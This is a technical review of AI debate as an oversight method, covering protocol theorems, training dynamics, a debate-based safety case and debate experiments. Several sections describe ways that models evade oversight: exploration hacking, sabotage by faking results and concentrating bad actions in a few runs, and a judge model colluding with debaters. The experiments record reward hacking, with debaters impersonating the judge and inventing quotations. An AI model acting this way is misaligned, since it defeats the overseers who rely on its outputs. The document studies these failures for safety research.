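| Robust, independent questions | All | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
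| Robust, dependent questions | All | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, with cryptography | Polynomial time | 1/ε | 1/ε + n |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | Polynomial time | 1 | n |

### What the judge gives up

Doubly-efficient debate needs at most one human answer per debate when the oracle's answers are fixed, whereas the robust protocols need a number that grows with 1/ε. The judge also needs more computation in the robust protocols. In the first row, a larger ε lowers 1/ε but raises εℓD, so their sum is at least about 9,000 for a million questions and a depth of 20. In debate, the judge's time grows only with the logarithm of the length of the run.

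A larger limitation is that requiring robustness excludes many of the tasks for which people want oversight. Chen and colleagues' own opening example is contract review, where one bad sentence in 10,000 is enough to change the verdict. The procedure is therefore not robust in any useful sense, and the judge has to read about as many sentences as the contract contains.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing each question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects the output from scattered human mistakes, but Alice can concentrate her lies on one sentence. If the procedure asks nine people about each of the 10,000 sentences, she needs to change only five of the 90,000 answers, all about the bad sentence. The judge would need more than 20,000 checks, over twice the number of sentences. Distributing the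 repeats differently doesn't help, because some sentence will always get at most one ten-thousandth of them. They leave open how far redundancy can extend their method.

Prover-estimator debate stays sound when stability fails, but this protocol can lose soundness when robustness fails. An honest Alice still wins, but the protocol may also accept a false claim. A developer who wrongly believes that a procedure is robust may therefore not notice a problem.

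The low-degree protocol avoids the need for robustness by assuming that a polynomial of modest degree gives the oracle's answers. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes her questions and another that encodes the answers. The judge picks a random point in a huge finite field and queries the oracle once there. Two different polynomials of limited degree agree at only a few points, so a false set of answers almost certainly fails. But the random point is almost never a question in ordinary language, so a person couldn't answer it. The protocol suits databases better, because any database extends to a low-degree polynomial. Even then, the value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the judge trusts must be able to compute it.

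Human error matters in the robust protocols too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that executes every check exactly. In the example with customer reviews, if a person overlooks one false entry in 20, 90 checks still catch a lying Alice almost 99 per cent of the time. Mistaking correct entries for false ones does more harm, because the judge rejects after a single mismatch. If the person misreads one correct entry in 100, an honest Alice fails about 60 per cent of the time. If Alice mispredicts one human answer in 1,000, she fails about 9 per cent of the time even with a perfect checker.

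### Training without an opponent

Suppose there is no Bob, and Alice announces yes or no, proves her answer, and earns a point if the judge accepts. The argument used to limit lying in doubly-efficient debate then gives g ≤ alpha / (c − s), where g is the fraction of questions she answers wrongly. This is half the earlier limit, because only Alice has to be close to her best response. With c at 1, s below 1 per cent and alpha at 0.01, she lies on at most about 1 per cent of questions. An untrained or deceptive Alice may have a large alpha and answer wrongly all the time, but the judge will still reject nearly all her wrong answers. In debate, that would depend on how well the developer had trained Bob.

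*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) builds a theory of training around this separation. It starts with a verifier V that a person has written and proved sound for some task. A *self-proving model* gives an answer and then responds to V's queries until V accepts or rejects. Soundness means that, on every input, no prover can get a wrong answer accepted with probability greater than s. The theory adds a guarantee about the model, called *verifiability*, that V accepts the model's own answer with probability at least β on inputs drawn from a given distribution.

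Soundness is a property of V, so nothing the model learns can weaken it. Training affects only β, which is an average. A model with β at 90 per cent and s at 1 per cent must be right on at least 89 per cent of inputs. The user can also run V on a particular answer, which is more informative than an average benchmark score. If V rejects the answer, the model may still be right but unable to prove it.

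For example, Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answers. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 24 and 90 is 6, a model can point out that 6 = 4 × 24 − 90. Any common divisor of 24 and 90 must also divide 4 × 24 − 90, so none can be larger than 6. V only has to check that the equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. No model can produce such a proof for 3 or 12, however it was trained.

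Amit and colleagues propose two ways of raising β. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates records of conversations that V accepted. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, it talks to V and learns from the conversations that end in acceptance. Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a widely used method for training language models, as an implementation of the second. But their guarantee applies only when the verifier is sound, which rules out a set of software tests that some incorrect program can pass.

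Hammond and Adam-Day note that self-proving models rely on hand-crafted verifiers, and Amit and colleagues don't address which tasks have a verifier. The protocols of Chen and colleagues supply verifiers for some tasks that involve human judgement, so in principle a developer could train a self-proving model against them. Chen and colleagues list experiments as future work, including finding out which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

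### Reasons to keep the second debater

The strongest reason to use debate is that it covers more computations. When the oracle's answers are fixed, the doubly-efficient protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle any polynomial-time procedure, including the contract review, where spot checks fail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no single-prover protocol works for every computation that consults an oracle.

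In their 2026 paper on the judge's time, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give another reason, which is that the judge only has to decide between competing solutions rather than solve the problem. In the single-prover model, the judge must at least have a description of the procedure that would solve it. Chen and colleagues ask whether a protocol could work without such a description, for tasks that people don't know how to do. Doubly-efficient debate has a similar limitation, since it needs a procedure for checking any plan that Alice proposes. Recursive debate requires less, because Alice chooses how to split her claim, but it needs a capable Bob to keep her honest.

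## What training must supply before the guarantees apply

The theorems about debate prove that good strategies exist and that debaters lie little in equilibrium. A developer starts with two neural networks and a payoff after each debate, and must train the networks to play strategies that the theorems cover.

### An honest strategy that Alice can find

The prover's guarantee requires provability, which means Alice must have an available strategy that answers every subclaim correctly. If a model has learned from thousands of examples which experiments tend to work, but can't break that knowledge down into claims it can defend, it has no honest winning strategy to learn. Training will then favour whatever other strategy earns the most reward, which may be to give a wrong answer with a better argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considers this problem especially plausible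 in AI research, where taste and plans can be hard to defend step by step.

Even if the honest strategy is available, reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that a model tries. If Alice produces the winning honest argument once in a million debates, it has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a run of 100,000. Training can then settle at a local equilibrium, where no small change to either model's weights helps, although a very different strategy would.

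A model may also deliberately avoid strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training can't reinforce them. This is called *exploration hacking*. For example, Bob might never use a type of counterargument that he doesn't want people to know about. Alice would then never learn to avoid the lies it exposes.

The safety case sketch therefore requires an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that neither model is missing a substantially higher reward, but it states that nobody yet knows how to obtain one. One idea is to sample many attempts from a model the developer trusts and keep the best. If the best of a thousand attempts scores well above the trained model, the trained model missed available reward. Another idea is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob. If her payoff hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking, but if Bob has been avoiding a counterargument,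 he can keep avoiding it during the extra training.

This approach spares the developer from having to define or detect scheming, because they only need to estimate how much reward a model is missing. It helps only if the reward is sound, since more exploration under a flawed reward may find more ways to exploit the flaw.

### A Bob who keeps up

In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob's weights several times for each update to Alice's. Alice should learn only from debates in which Bob plays close to his best response to her current strategy. Otherwise, training rewards her for tricks that work only because Bob hasn't yet learned to counter them.

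A small game shows the difference this makes. A coder hides a bug in one of two files and a reviewer opens one of them. Both may choose at random. If the coder picks the first file with probability ½ + u and the reviewer opens that file with probability ½ + v, the bug escapes with probability ½ − 2uv. In equilibrium, u and v are both zero.

Suppose the coder starts at 60 per cent and the reviewer at 50, and both follow their gradients at the same time with a step size of 0.1. The reviewer learns to open the first file more often, the coder moves to the second, the reviewer follows, and the coder moves back. Each cycle takes about 32 updates. Every update multiplies u² + v² by 1.04, so the swings grow, and after about 85 updates the reviewer opens the same file every time.

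Now suppose the reviewer adapts fully before each update to the coder. As long as the coder favours the first file even slightly, the reviewer always opens that file, and the coder's next update lowers the coder's use of it by ten percentage points. Once the coder no longer favours the first file, it stays within ten points of an even split. The reviewer still switches between files, but an equilibrium with the coder as leader requires only that the reviewer replies well to the current coder.

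Some researchers update both players together and let the follower learn faster. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses this method to fine-tune language models. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), leader and follower both start from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the follower's learning rate is 2.5 times the leader's. (The score in that game is how much five preference models disagree, so it isn't a debate.)

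According to *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the theory behind this method requires both learning rates to shrink over time and the leader's to become negligible compared with the follower's, so a fixed ratio is not enough. Even then, the pair is guaranteed to reach only a first-order stationary point, where no small change to the weights helps. The equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate requires that large changes not help either.

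### How many debates before honesty pays visibly

Honesty must also earn enough extra reward to be detectable in training. With six subclaims per claim and three levels, ordinary recursive debate needs about 216 debates to produce a useful signal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' ρ^d estimate gives about 64 for prover-estimator debate when ρ is 4.

The figure of 64 comes from average payoffs, but individual payoffs also vary by chance. For example, a program might have one faulty piece out of 216, which neither debater can locate. If Alice claims that the program is correct and bets in every round, while Bob spreads the fault evenly over the pieces, her average payoff is zero. Admitting the fault would earn her the opening reward of 1/256, or about 0.004. But her payoff from lying has a standard deviation of about 0.083 per debate, which is 21 times the difference that training has to detect.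 The noise in her average shrinks to the size of that difference only after about 450 debates.

The same calculation for deeper arguments gives:

| Levels | Ordinary recursive debate (6^d) | Prover-estimator estimate (4^d) | Prover-estimator debate with noise, one hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216 | 64 | 450 |
| 6 | 47,000 | 4,100 | 9,200 |
| 10 | 60 million | 1 million | 470,000 |

For this lie, the new protocol gives a weaker signal than the old one at three levels and a far stronger one at ten. The numbers depend on how Alice bets. If she always said "about right", she would earn exactly zero in every round and there would be no noise to average out.

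### What Alice's payoff reveals

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a developer can "read off" whether training has succeeded from Alice's expected payoff. They assume that the training method converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium, so Bob is close to his best response. Without that assumption, Alice's payoff can also be high because Bob is responding poorly.

Suppose Bob gives every claim a probability of 50 per cent. Alice announces a wrong answer, says "about right" in each round, and steers the debate to a claim that is obviously true. She then bets "too low" and wins half of the final stake. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, this is 128 times what an honest Alice can count on.

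The estimator's guarantee makes it possible to calculate how good Bob has to be. Let v be Alice's average payoff, g the fraction of questions she answers wrongly, and beta the amount by which Bob falls short of his best response. His best response would hold her to (1 − g)/ρ^(d+1) + η, so

v ≤ (1 − g)/ρ^(d+1) + η + beta, and therefore g ≤ 1 − ρ^(d+1) × (v − η − beta).

Suppose v, the payoff of an honest Alice against an honest Bob, is 1/256. If η and β add up to 0.0002, she is wrong on at most 5 per cent of questions. If they add up to 0.002, the limit is 51 per cent, and at 0.004 there is no limit.

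| Alice's average payoff | What a developer can conclude |
|---|---|
| Clearly below 1/ρ^(d+1) | She isn't playing the honest strategy, or too many of her arguments fail the conditions |
| Close to 1/ρ^(d+1) | Most of her answers are right if Bob is close to his best response; otherwise nothing |
| Clearly above 1/ρ^(d+1) + η | Bob isn't close to his best response |

The conclusion in the first row holds however well Bob plays, because the honest strategy earns at least its minimum against every opponent. The developer can therefore detect a failure from the payoff alone, but also needs to know beta to establish success. Training Bob further against a frozen Alice gives only a lower bound on beta. Measuring v precisely enough also takes many debates. If Alice's payoffs vary as much as in the example with 216 pieces, bringing the standard error down to 0.0002 takes about 170,000 debates.

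### Learning that goes round in circles

Self-play found very strong strategies for Go, and Irving and colleagues hoped in 2018 that it would find approximate equilibria of debate and stay near them. Game theorists have since learned a lot about when learning algorithms converge in zero-sum games.

The circling in the game with two files is typical of games in which the players have to randomise. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved this for a large family of standard learning rules in zero-sum games. Almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often, whichever of these rules each player uses.

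The players' average strategies over time do approach equilibrium if both players use a learning rule whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Theorists measure the distance from equilibrium by the *duality gap*, which is the most Alice could gain by switching strategy plus the most Bob could gain. For the average strategies, this gap equals the two players' total regret divided by the number of rounds, so it shrinks to zero. In doubly-efficient debate, dividing the gap by c − s gives an upper limit on lying.

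A developer could use the average by saving every version of each model and picking one at random for each debate. In doubly-efficient debate this is safe, because the honest strategies beat any mixture of opponents. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's guarantee covers a single known Alice, so the developer would have to tell Bob which version of her he is facing.

It would be simpler if the latest pair of models were itself close to equilibrium. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general way to turn guarantees about average play into guarantees about current play. The players proceed in phases and always play something close to their running average, so when the average is close to equilibrium, their current strategies are too.

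The method requires each player's payoff to be linear in that player's strategy. This is true when a strategy is a list of probabilities, since choosing between two plans with a coin toss gives the average of their payoffs. It isn't true of neural network weights, because averaging the weights of two debaters can produce a model that argues like neither of them.

The speed of convergence also depends on how much the players learn after each round. If they find out what every possible action would have earned, the gap in Cai and colleagues' method shrinks as (log N)/T, where N is the number of actions and T the number of rounds. If they see only their own payoff, as debaters do, it shrinks roughly as (N/T)^(1/5). A 100-bit statement can take about 10³⁰ forms, so this second bound is uninformative until the models have held more than 10³⁰ debates. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with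 Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) improves the dependence on T to about T^(−1/4) in a related setting with payoff-only feedback.

*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) proves much faster convergence for another learning rule. The gap shrinks by a constant factor per round, but this factor depends on the game and can be close to 1. The proof shows that the rule reaches an approximate equilibrium in any finite zero-sum game, but it covers convergence to an exact equilibrium only when that equilibrium is unique. Honest equilibria often aren't unique. For example, in the small game where a challenged liar loses a point, there is an honest equilibrium for every rate at which Bob challenges at least half the time.

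### Games with too many moves to list

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* handles the large number of possible statements, N, by assuming that a player can call an oracle that returns the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. If the oracle always returns the exact best reply, an efficient learner can't in general avoid regret of order √N, which is about 10¹⁵ for 100-bit statements. If the learner can add random noise to the payoffs before the oracle chooses, the regret over T rounds falls to order √(T ln N), because the opponent can no longer predict and exploit the next reply.

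This makes large games manageable in principle. Ignoring constants, two players who choose among 10³⁰ statements would need about 1.7 billion rounds to reduce their average regret to 0.0002, the accuracy the equilibrium theorem required for ρ = 4 and three levels. But the theory assumes the oracle exists, and an oracle that finds Bob's best reply to Alice is what a developer would be trying to train. The paper's test used GPT-3.5 on 100 reading questions. Noise in the scores and in the debaters' choice of words led the judge to the right answer more often, but nobody trained the models' weights.

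### Debaters who know the same things

In the proof, Bob can run copies of Alice, so she can't benefit from knowing where a bug is. A trained Bob has to learn what she knows in some other way, which is why Irving requires the debaters to be similar models.

One way to keep their knowledge equal is to use one set of weights for both roles, with different prompts. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* suggests this for its leader and follower because it saves memory. But sharing weights conflicts with the advice to let Bob catch up, since each update to Bob also changes Alice. Separate weights solve that problem, but then the two models can learn different things. Alice, who writes code, may pick up quirks of the codebase that Bob, who only estimates probabilities, never needed to learn.

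Shared weights also don't give Bob the information Alice gathered before the debate. If she tried a thousand plans and chose the one whose flaw was hardest to see, Bob starts at a disadvantage unless he can read the record of her search.

### Mistakes that most people share

Random mistakes by human judges should average out during training, but debaters learn to exploit systematic ones. In prover-estimator debate, inconsistent human judgement can leave Bob, the estimator, with no good estimate to give.

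If people tend to believe both reassurances and warnings, Alice can split the claim "this plan is safe" into either, and people will accept them. She waits for Bob's probability. If it is 50 per cent or more, she bets "too high" and uses the warnings. Otherwise, she bets "too low" and uses the reassurances. Judged by what people will say, Bob is always wrong by at least one half. If both ways of splitting are stable, Alice earns at least half of the first round's stake. With ρ at 4 and three levels, this is 1/128, twice what she is guaranteed by playing honestly, and Bob can't prevent it even if he knows her whole strategy. The soundness proof doesn't apply here because it assumes that the true answers to the subclaims always imply the same answer to the main claim.

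Alice can also use one term in different senses in different subclaims. The judge sees only the last claim and may not notice the change in meaning. Cross-examination would catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests combining cross-examination with prover-estimator debate, or letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

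In practice, a second source of error comes from using a model to predict human verdicts, since people can't judge every debate. The developer then has to show both that human verdicts are correct and that the model predicts them accurately. Trial debates in mathematics can test human judges against known answers, though good judgement in mathematics may not carry over to questions without known answers. A capable judge model might also misreport human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

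### Questions unlike the training questions

New kinds of question can make Bob's estimates useless. A model might also recognise that training is over and change its behaviour. The safety case sketch tries to deal with both problems by continuing training throughout deployment. The developer keeps holding debates about the model's answers and actions, and updates the model after every k decisions.

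This works only if a few bad decisions can't do much damage before the next update. If one decision can cost at most C, then over T decisions the model's total loss compared with an aligned system is of order

C × k × √T + C × ε × T,

where ε is the error rate that remains after training. Ignoring constants, take k = 10 and ε = 2 per cent. Over 10,000 decisions, the first term is 1,000 C and the second 200 C. Over a million, they are 10,000 C and 20,000 C. In a long deployment, most of the damage therefore comes from mistakes that further training never removes. If a single decision could be catastrophic, continued training would come too late.

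### What a safety case would rest on

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch of a safety case based on debate concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time and sends out something like a research paper, after which the developer resets the data centre. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time.

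The steps of the argument have very different kinds of support:

| Step | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|
| An efficient pair of models in approximate equilibrium exists | A proof |
| Training has settled | Diminishing returns and reasonable-looking outputs |
| Training can find the equilibrium in realistic time | Weak evidence from much simpler games |
| Exploration hacking is the main obstacle | A hunch, with no evidence listed |
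| The models aren't exploration hacking | Exploration guarantees, which don't exist yet |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as a full check of every argument | A proof |
| Human judgement, and the model that predicts it, are good enough | Trial debates and tests of the judge model |
| Small errors don't change the result of the full check | No evidence listed |
| The error rate stays low during deployment | Continued training, correctly set up |
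| A few errors can't cause a disaster | An analysis of possible attacks |

Theorems support only two of the ten steps, and those two can also fail. The sketch appeared in May 2025 and relied on the prover-estimator protocol, which was then forthcoming. The protocol's main theorem contained the error that Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026. According to the sketch, the argument is not strong with current techniques.

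The last step also needs more than a low average error rate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and needs 50 bad ones for successful sabotage. An error rate of 2 per cent means an average of 20 bad actions per run, but the agent could reach that average by taking 50 bad actions in two runs out of five and none in the others. The theorems allow this because they limit only the total. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate across runs, but doesn't stop it from concentrating its errors in one.

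*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have mostly used it to justify a system that already exists. For debate, following the engineers' practice would mean deciding before training how to measure Bob's distance from his best response and how large a distance should stop the run.

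## Experiments with trained debaters

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe the first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. Neither model learned much.

The experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Each debate starts from the claim that a particular answer is right, with Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator. At the end, larger language models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replace the human and check the last subclaim several times, and the majority result decides.

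Both debaters started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, but had separate weights. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question in each. After every iteration, Guan and Hou trained Bob to lower his Brier score, the average squared difference between his probabilities and the verdicts on the subclaims. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. After every fifth iteration, they also trained Alice by reinforcement learning. They rewarded her for finding subclaims that Bob had misjudged and for splits that led to right answers, and penalised her for moving away from the original model.

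Bob's Brier score fluctuated and improved at most slightly early on. His accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, which he could also have reached by calling every subclaim true if 60 per cent of them were true. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her outputs stayed close to the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to run 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob's estimates stayed near 50 per cent even though he could read the passage.

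In the abstract, Guan and Hou write that the debaters converge to degenerate strategies or to equilibria that convey no information, but their measurements don't show convergence. Alice had at most 20 updates in 100 iterations and barely changed. Guan and Hou describe two trained baselines, one that answers directly and one in which a challenger picks the subclaim to attack, but give no scores for either. They also give no final accuracy for prover-estimator debate, so readers can't tell whether debate made the answers better or worse.

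### Which of the theorem's conditions held

The paper came out on 23 June 2026, a month before the corrected theorem, and cites the 2025 version. Its use of the earlier version matters little, because the rules it describes differ from those in both versions.

| The corrected theorem assumes | In Guan and Hou's experiment |
|---|---|
| Alice chooses her answer | The answer comes from a base model or from the list of options |
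| Bob gives a joint distribution for the subclaims | Bob gives separate probabilities, or one distribution over the subclaims |
| Alice bets on the direction of Bob's errors | The paper describes no bets |
| The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round | The paper describes no growing stakes |
| Bob loses what Alice gains | Bob minimises his Brier score |
| Alice can split claims stably and answer every subclaim | Her subclaims drift away from the original claim |
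| Bob is close to his best response | His estimates don't reliably improve |
| The last verdict is right | The verdicts are noisy |

A run that meets so few of these conditions can't count against the theorem, and Guan and Hou agree that they haven't refuted the protocol. But they also call the failures structural, meaning that neither scale nor the implementation explains them. To show that, they would need a run in which Alice split claims sensibly, Bob's probabilities were good, and training still failed. The results are better evidence about the set-up than about the training method, because Bob had little to learn from unrelated subclaims with unreliable labels. Guan and Hou's plan for future work would separate the possible causes by first making the verdicts reliable, then training Bob alone on a cleaned set of subclaims, and only then letting the two models adapt to each other.

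### Training a solver against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger experiment at Google DeepMind, with a simpler game. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Alice solves a competition-style maths problem and Bob writes a short critique. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then votes eight times on whether her final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles and learns from both, while the judge stays fixed. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice for matching them.

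| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, without Bob | 72.6% | Falls |
| The judge, with Bob | 74.7% | Stays near the peak |
| The correct answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between the first row and the last. That is only two percentage points, and the estimate is based on four runs with Bob, three without him and one with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but say this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

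Bob was more useful after Alice's accuracy peaked. Without him, Alice learned to add comments in which she impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, she did this in about 90 per cent of her solutions. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, so a developer without correct answers couldn't tell when to stop training. With Bob in the game, stopping late did much less harm.

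During training, Alice also learned to ignore a prompt that told her to give wrong answers, and she reached about the same peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a prompt is easier to overcome than a habit the model has learned.

Bob learned to point out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but also to quibble about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solutions. Giving Alice a rebuttal recovered most of the accuracy lost with the weaker judge. In a post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie. The developer keeps only Alice's first answer, so Bob's job is to attack it as hard as he can, whether or not it is right.

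That defence works only if Alice can survive Bob's attacks when she is right. In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The model could already solve nearly two thirds of the problems before training, so Bob must have beaten many correct answers. Either Alice had no honest strategy that beat every opponent in that game, or training had not found one. This is consistent with the theorems, which assume a judge who decides small questions correctly, whereas this judge read whole solutions and favoured long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words on Bob's critiques restored the balance between the debaters but made subtle errors harder to explain.

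### How much the players could still have gained

To see whether training had settled, Kenton and colleagues matched each version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training, 5 per cent of the run apart. Bob's later versions did better for about the first quarter of training, and Alice's for about the first 40 per cent. After that, the win rates were fairly stable and showed no clear cycles.

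This is some evidence against rapid improvement, but it doesn't show that alpha is small, because two versions of Bob so close together have mostly the same blind spots. Nobody trained a fresh Bob on the debate reward against the finished Alice.

In a side experiment, the researchers trained new Bobs against an Alice who had not learned from debate, using the correct answers as a guide. One Bob learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well. Another, trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict, improved only slowly. Bob may therefore lack a good honest strategy even when he knows that Alice is wrong. If so, a true equilibrium could still contain many wrong answers, because the gap between c and s would be narrow.

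Debaters can also look for better replies with less compute by writing many and keeping the best. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), on 28 questions from programming, formal mathematics and visual puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model estimated how likely each solution was to win. The group could then calculate what would happen if Alice submitted the best of n solutions and Bob replied with the best of m critiques.

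On the programming questions without a critic, choosing Alice's most convincing solution raised her win rate but lowered her accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. But replacing a typical critique with the best of ten made no clear difference to accuracy in any of the three areas.

Picking the most damaging critique of each solution approximates a best response, but only among critiques that the model already tends to write. The method also treats each question separately, so it can't reinforce a trick that works on all of them, such as impersonating the judge, which Alice learned through training.

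This may explain an apparent conflict with the DeepMind experiment. In preliminary runs, critics that didn't learn were no better than no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob must train alongside Alice. Arcadia's Alice never had the chance to learn to exploit a fixed critic over many questions.

### What judge accuracy leaves out

Most debate experiments since 2021 have measured how often the judge picks the right side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier results as mixed. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer reading questions about texts they couldn't see in full. In 2023, when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, debate worked better than *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer.

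Two studies from 2024 extended this to language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues again hid the text from the judge. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues also tested debates without hidden information, which did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Both teams strengthened their debaters by choosing the best of several arguments. According to Arcadia Alignment, Khan's team chose using a placeholder for the opponent's turn, and Kenton's team asked a model which argument was most persuasive. Neither team searched for the best reply to a particular opponent.

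In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, while training a lone consultant brought no such gain. The researchers assigned the sides, so the debaters could not learn which answer to defend.

Carro and colleagues ran debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which they prompted but did not train. Their 507 human participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and by design about half started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the share of correct judgements from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy had no clear effect. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, though the drop could be due to chance. The strength of the judge seems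 to matter. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) reports gains over consultancy in code, logic and mathematics when Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged, but not in code or mathematics when Qwen3.5-35B debated and the much smaller Qwen3-4B judged.

When one debater defends the truth and the other a falsehood, judge accuracy is the honest debater's win rate against that particular opponent. A worst-case guarantee concerns the lowest win rate against any opponent, so a measured rate gives only an upper bound on it. In the human debates of Carro and colleagues, that bound is 57.6 per cent, averaged over their questions. A more skilful liar could lower the honest debater's win rate, and even a measured rate of 95 per cent would not rule out a liar who nearly always wins.

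Judge accuracy can also rise because the liar gets worse at lying, or fall while Alice's answers improve. Kenton and colleagues mention a concurrent experiment with similar rules in which Alice solved more problems correctly even as Bob learned to fool the judge with spurious critiques.

### New opponents for a frozen player

Anil and colleagues already dealt with this problem in their 2021 prover-verifier experiment. They pointed out that a verifier can be very accurate in training because it noticed a "tell", a quirk that distinguishes the prover's false claims from its true ones. Such a verifier hasn't learned to check claims, and a prover that drops the quirk will fool it.

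They therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways, by training the prover further and by adjusting the prover's messages directly. In one task the verifier had to determine the colour of a small plus sign but could look at only part of the image, and the prover could suggest where to look. After adversarial training, at least 99 per cent of the claims that the verifier accepted were true under both attacks. For a verifier that had trained with a cooperative prover, the figure was zero.

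In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to language models at OpenAI. Over several rounds, they trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions to school maths problems and a larger prover to write both correct solutions and convincing wrong ones. They then trained separate "sneaky" provers to attack the verifier from each round, and counted the training steps until one reliably fooled it.

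The attacks became harder with each round. When the verifier had about a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. With a thousandth, two of the three types of attack kept working until round 4. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no simple way to test a verifier against *all* sneaky provers, and an attack that fails after 8,000 steps might succeed after 80,000. Both experiments needed correct answers to train the verifier. Even so, they come closer to testing soundness than any measurement of judge accuracy does, because the attackers could adapt to a fixed verifier.

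### An experiment that could tell the guarantees apart

None of the debate experiments has applied this test to its finished debaters. It would need questions with known answers that the judge can't solve alone, and the researchers would keep those answers out of the debate reward. Starting from a trained pair, they could proceed as follows:

1. Freeze Alice and train several new Bobs against her on the debate reward, from different starting models and with increasing amounts of computing power. Do the same for new Alices against the frozen Bob. The largest gain that any newcomer makes over the player it replaces is a lower bound on alpha.
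2. Train some Alices to win only with wrong answers, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their sneaky provers. Record how often each one beats the frozen Bob, separately for each type of question.
3. Repeat the search on a pair with a deliberately planted weakness. If the newcomers don't find it, their failure against the real pair means little.

If each debate is either won or lost, detecting a gain in win rate as small as 0.01 at four standard errors takes up to about 80,000 debates with the old player and another 80,000 with the new one.

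For an equilibrium claim, the gains in the first step have to be small. A worst-case claim also requires the honest debater to keep winning without further training as its opponents become stronger. Suppose a frozen Bob beats 90 per cent of lies from new Alices, 75 per cent after they have ten times as much training, and 60 per cent after a hundred times. This trend suggests that a better liar would beat him, even though the first figure alone would look like strong evidence for honesty. If his win rate stayed at 90 per cent instead, the evidence for a worst-case guarantee would be much stronger.

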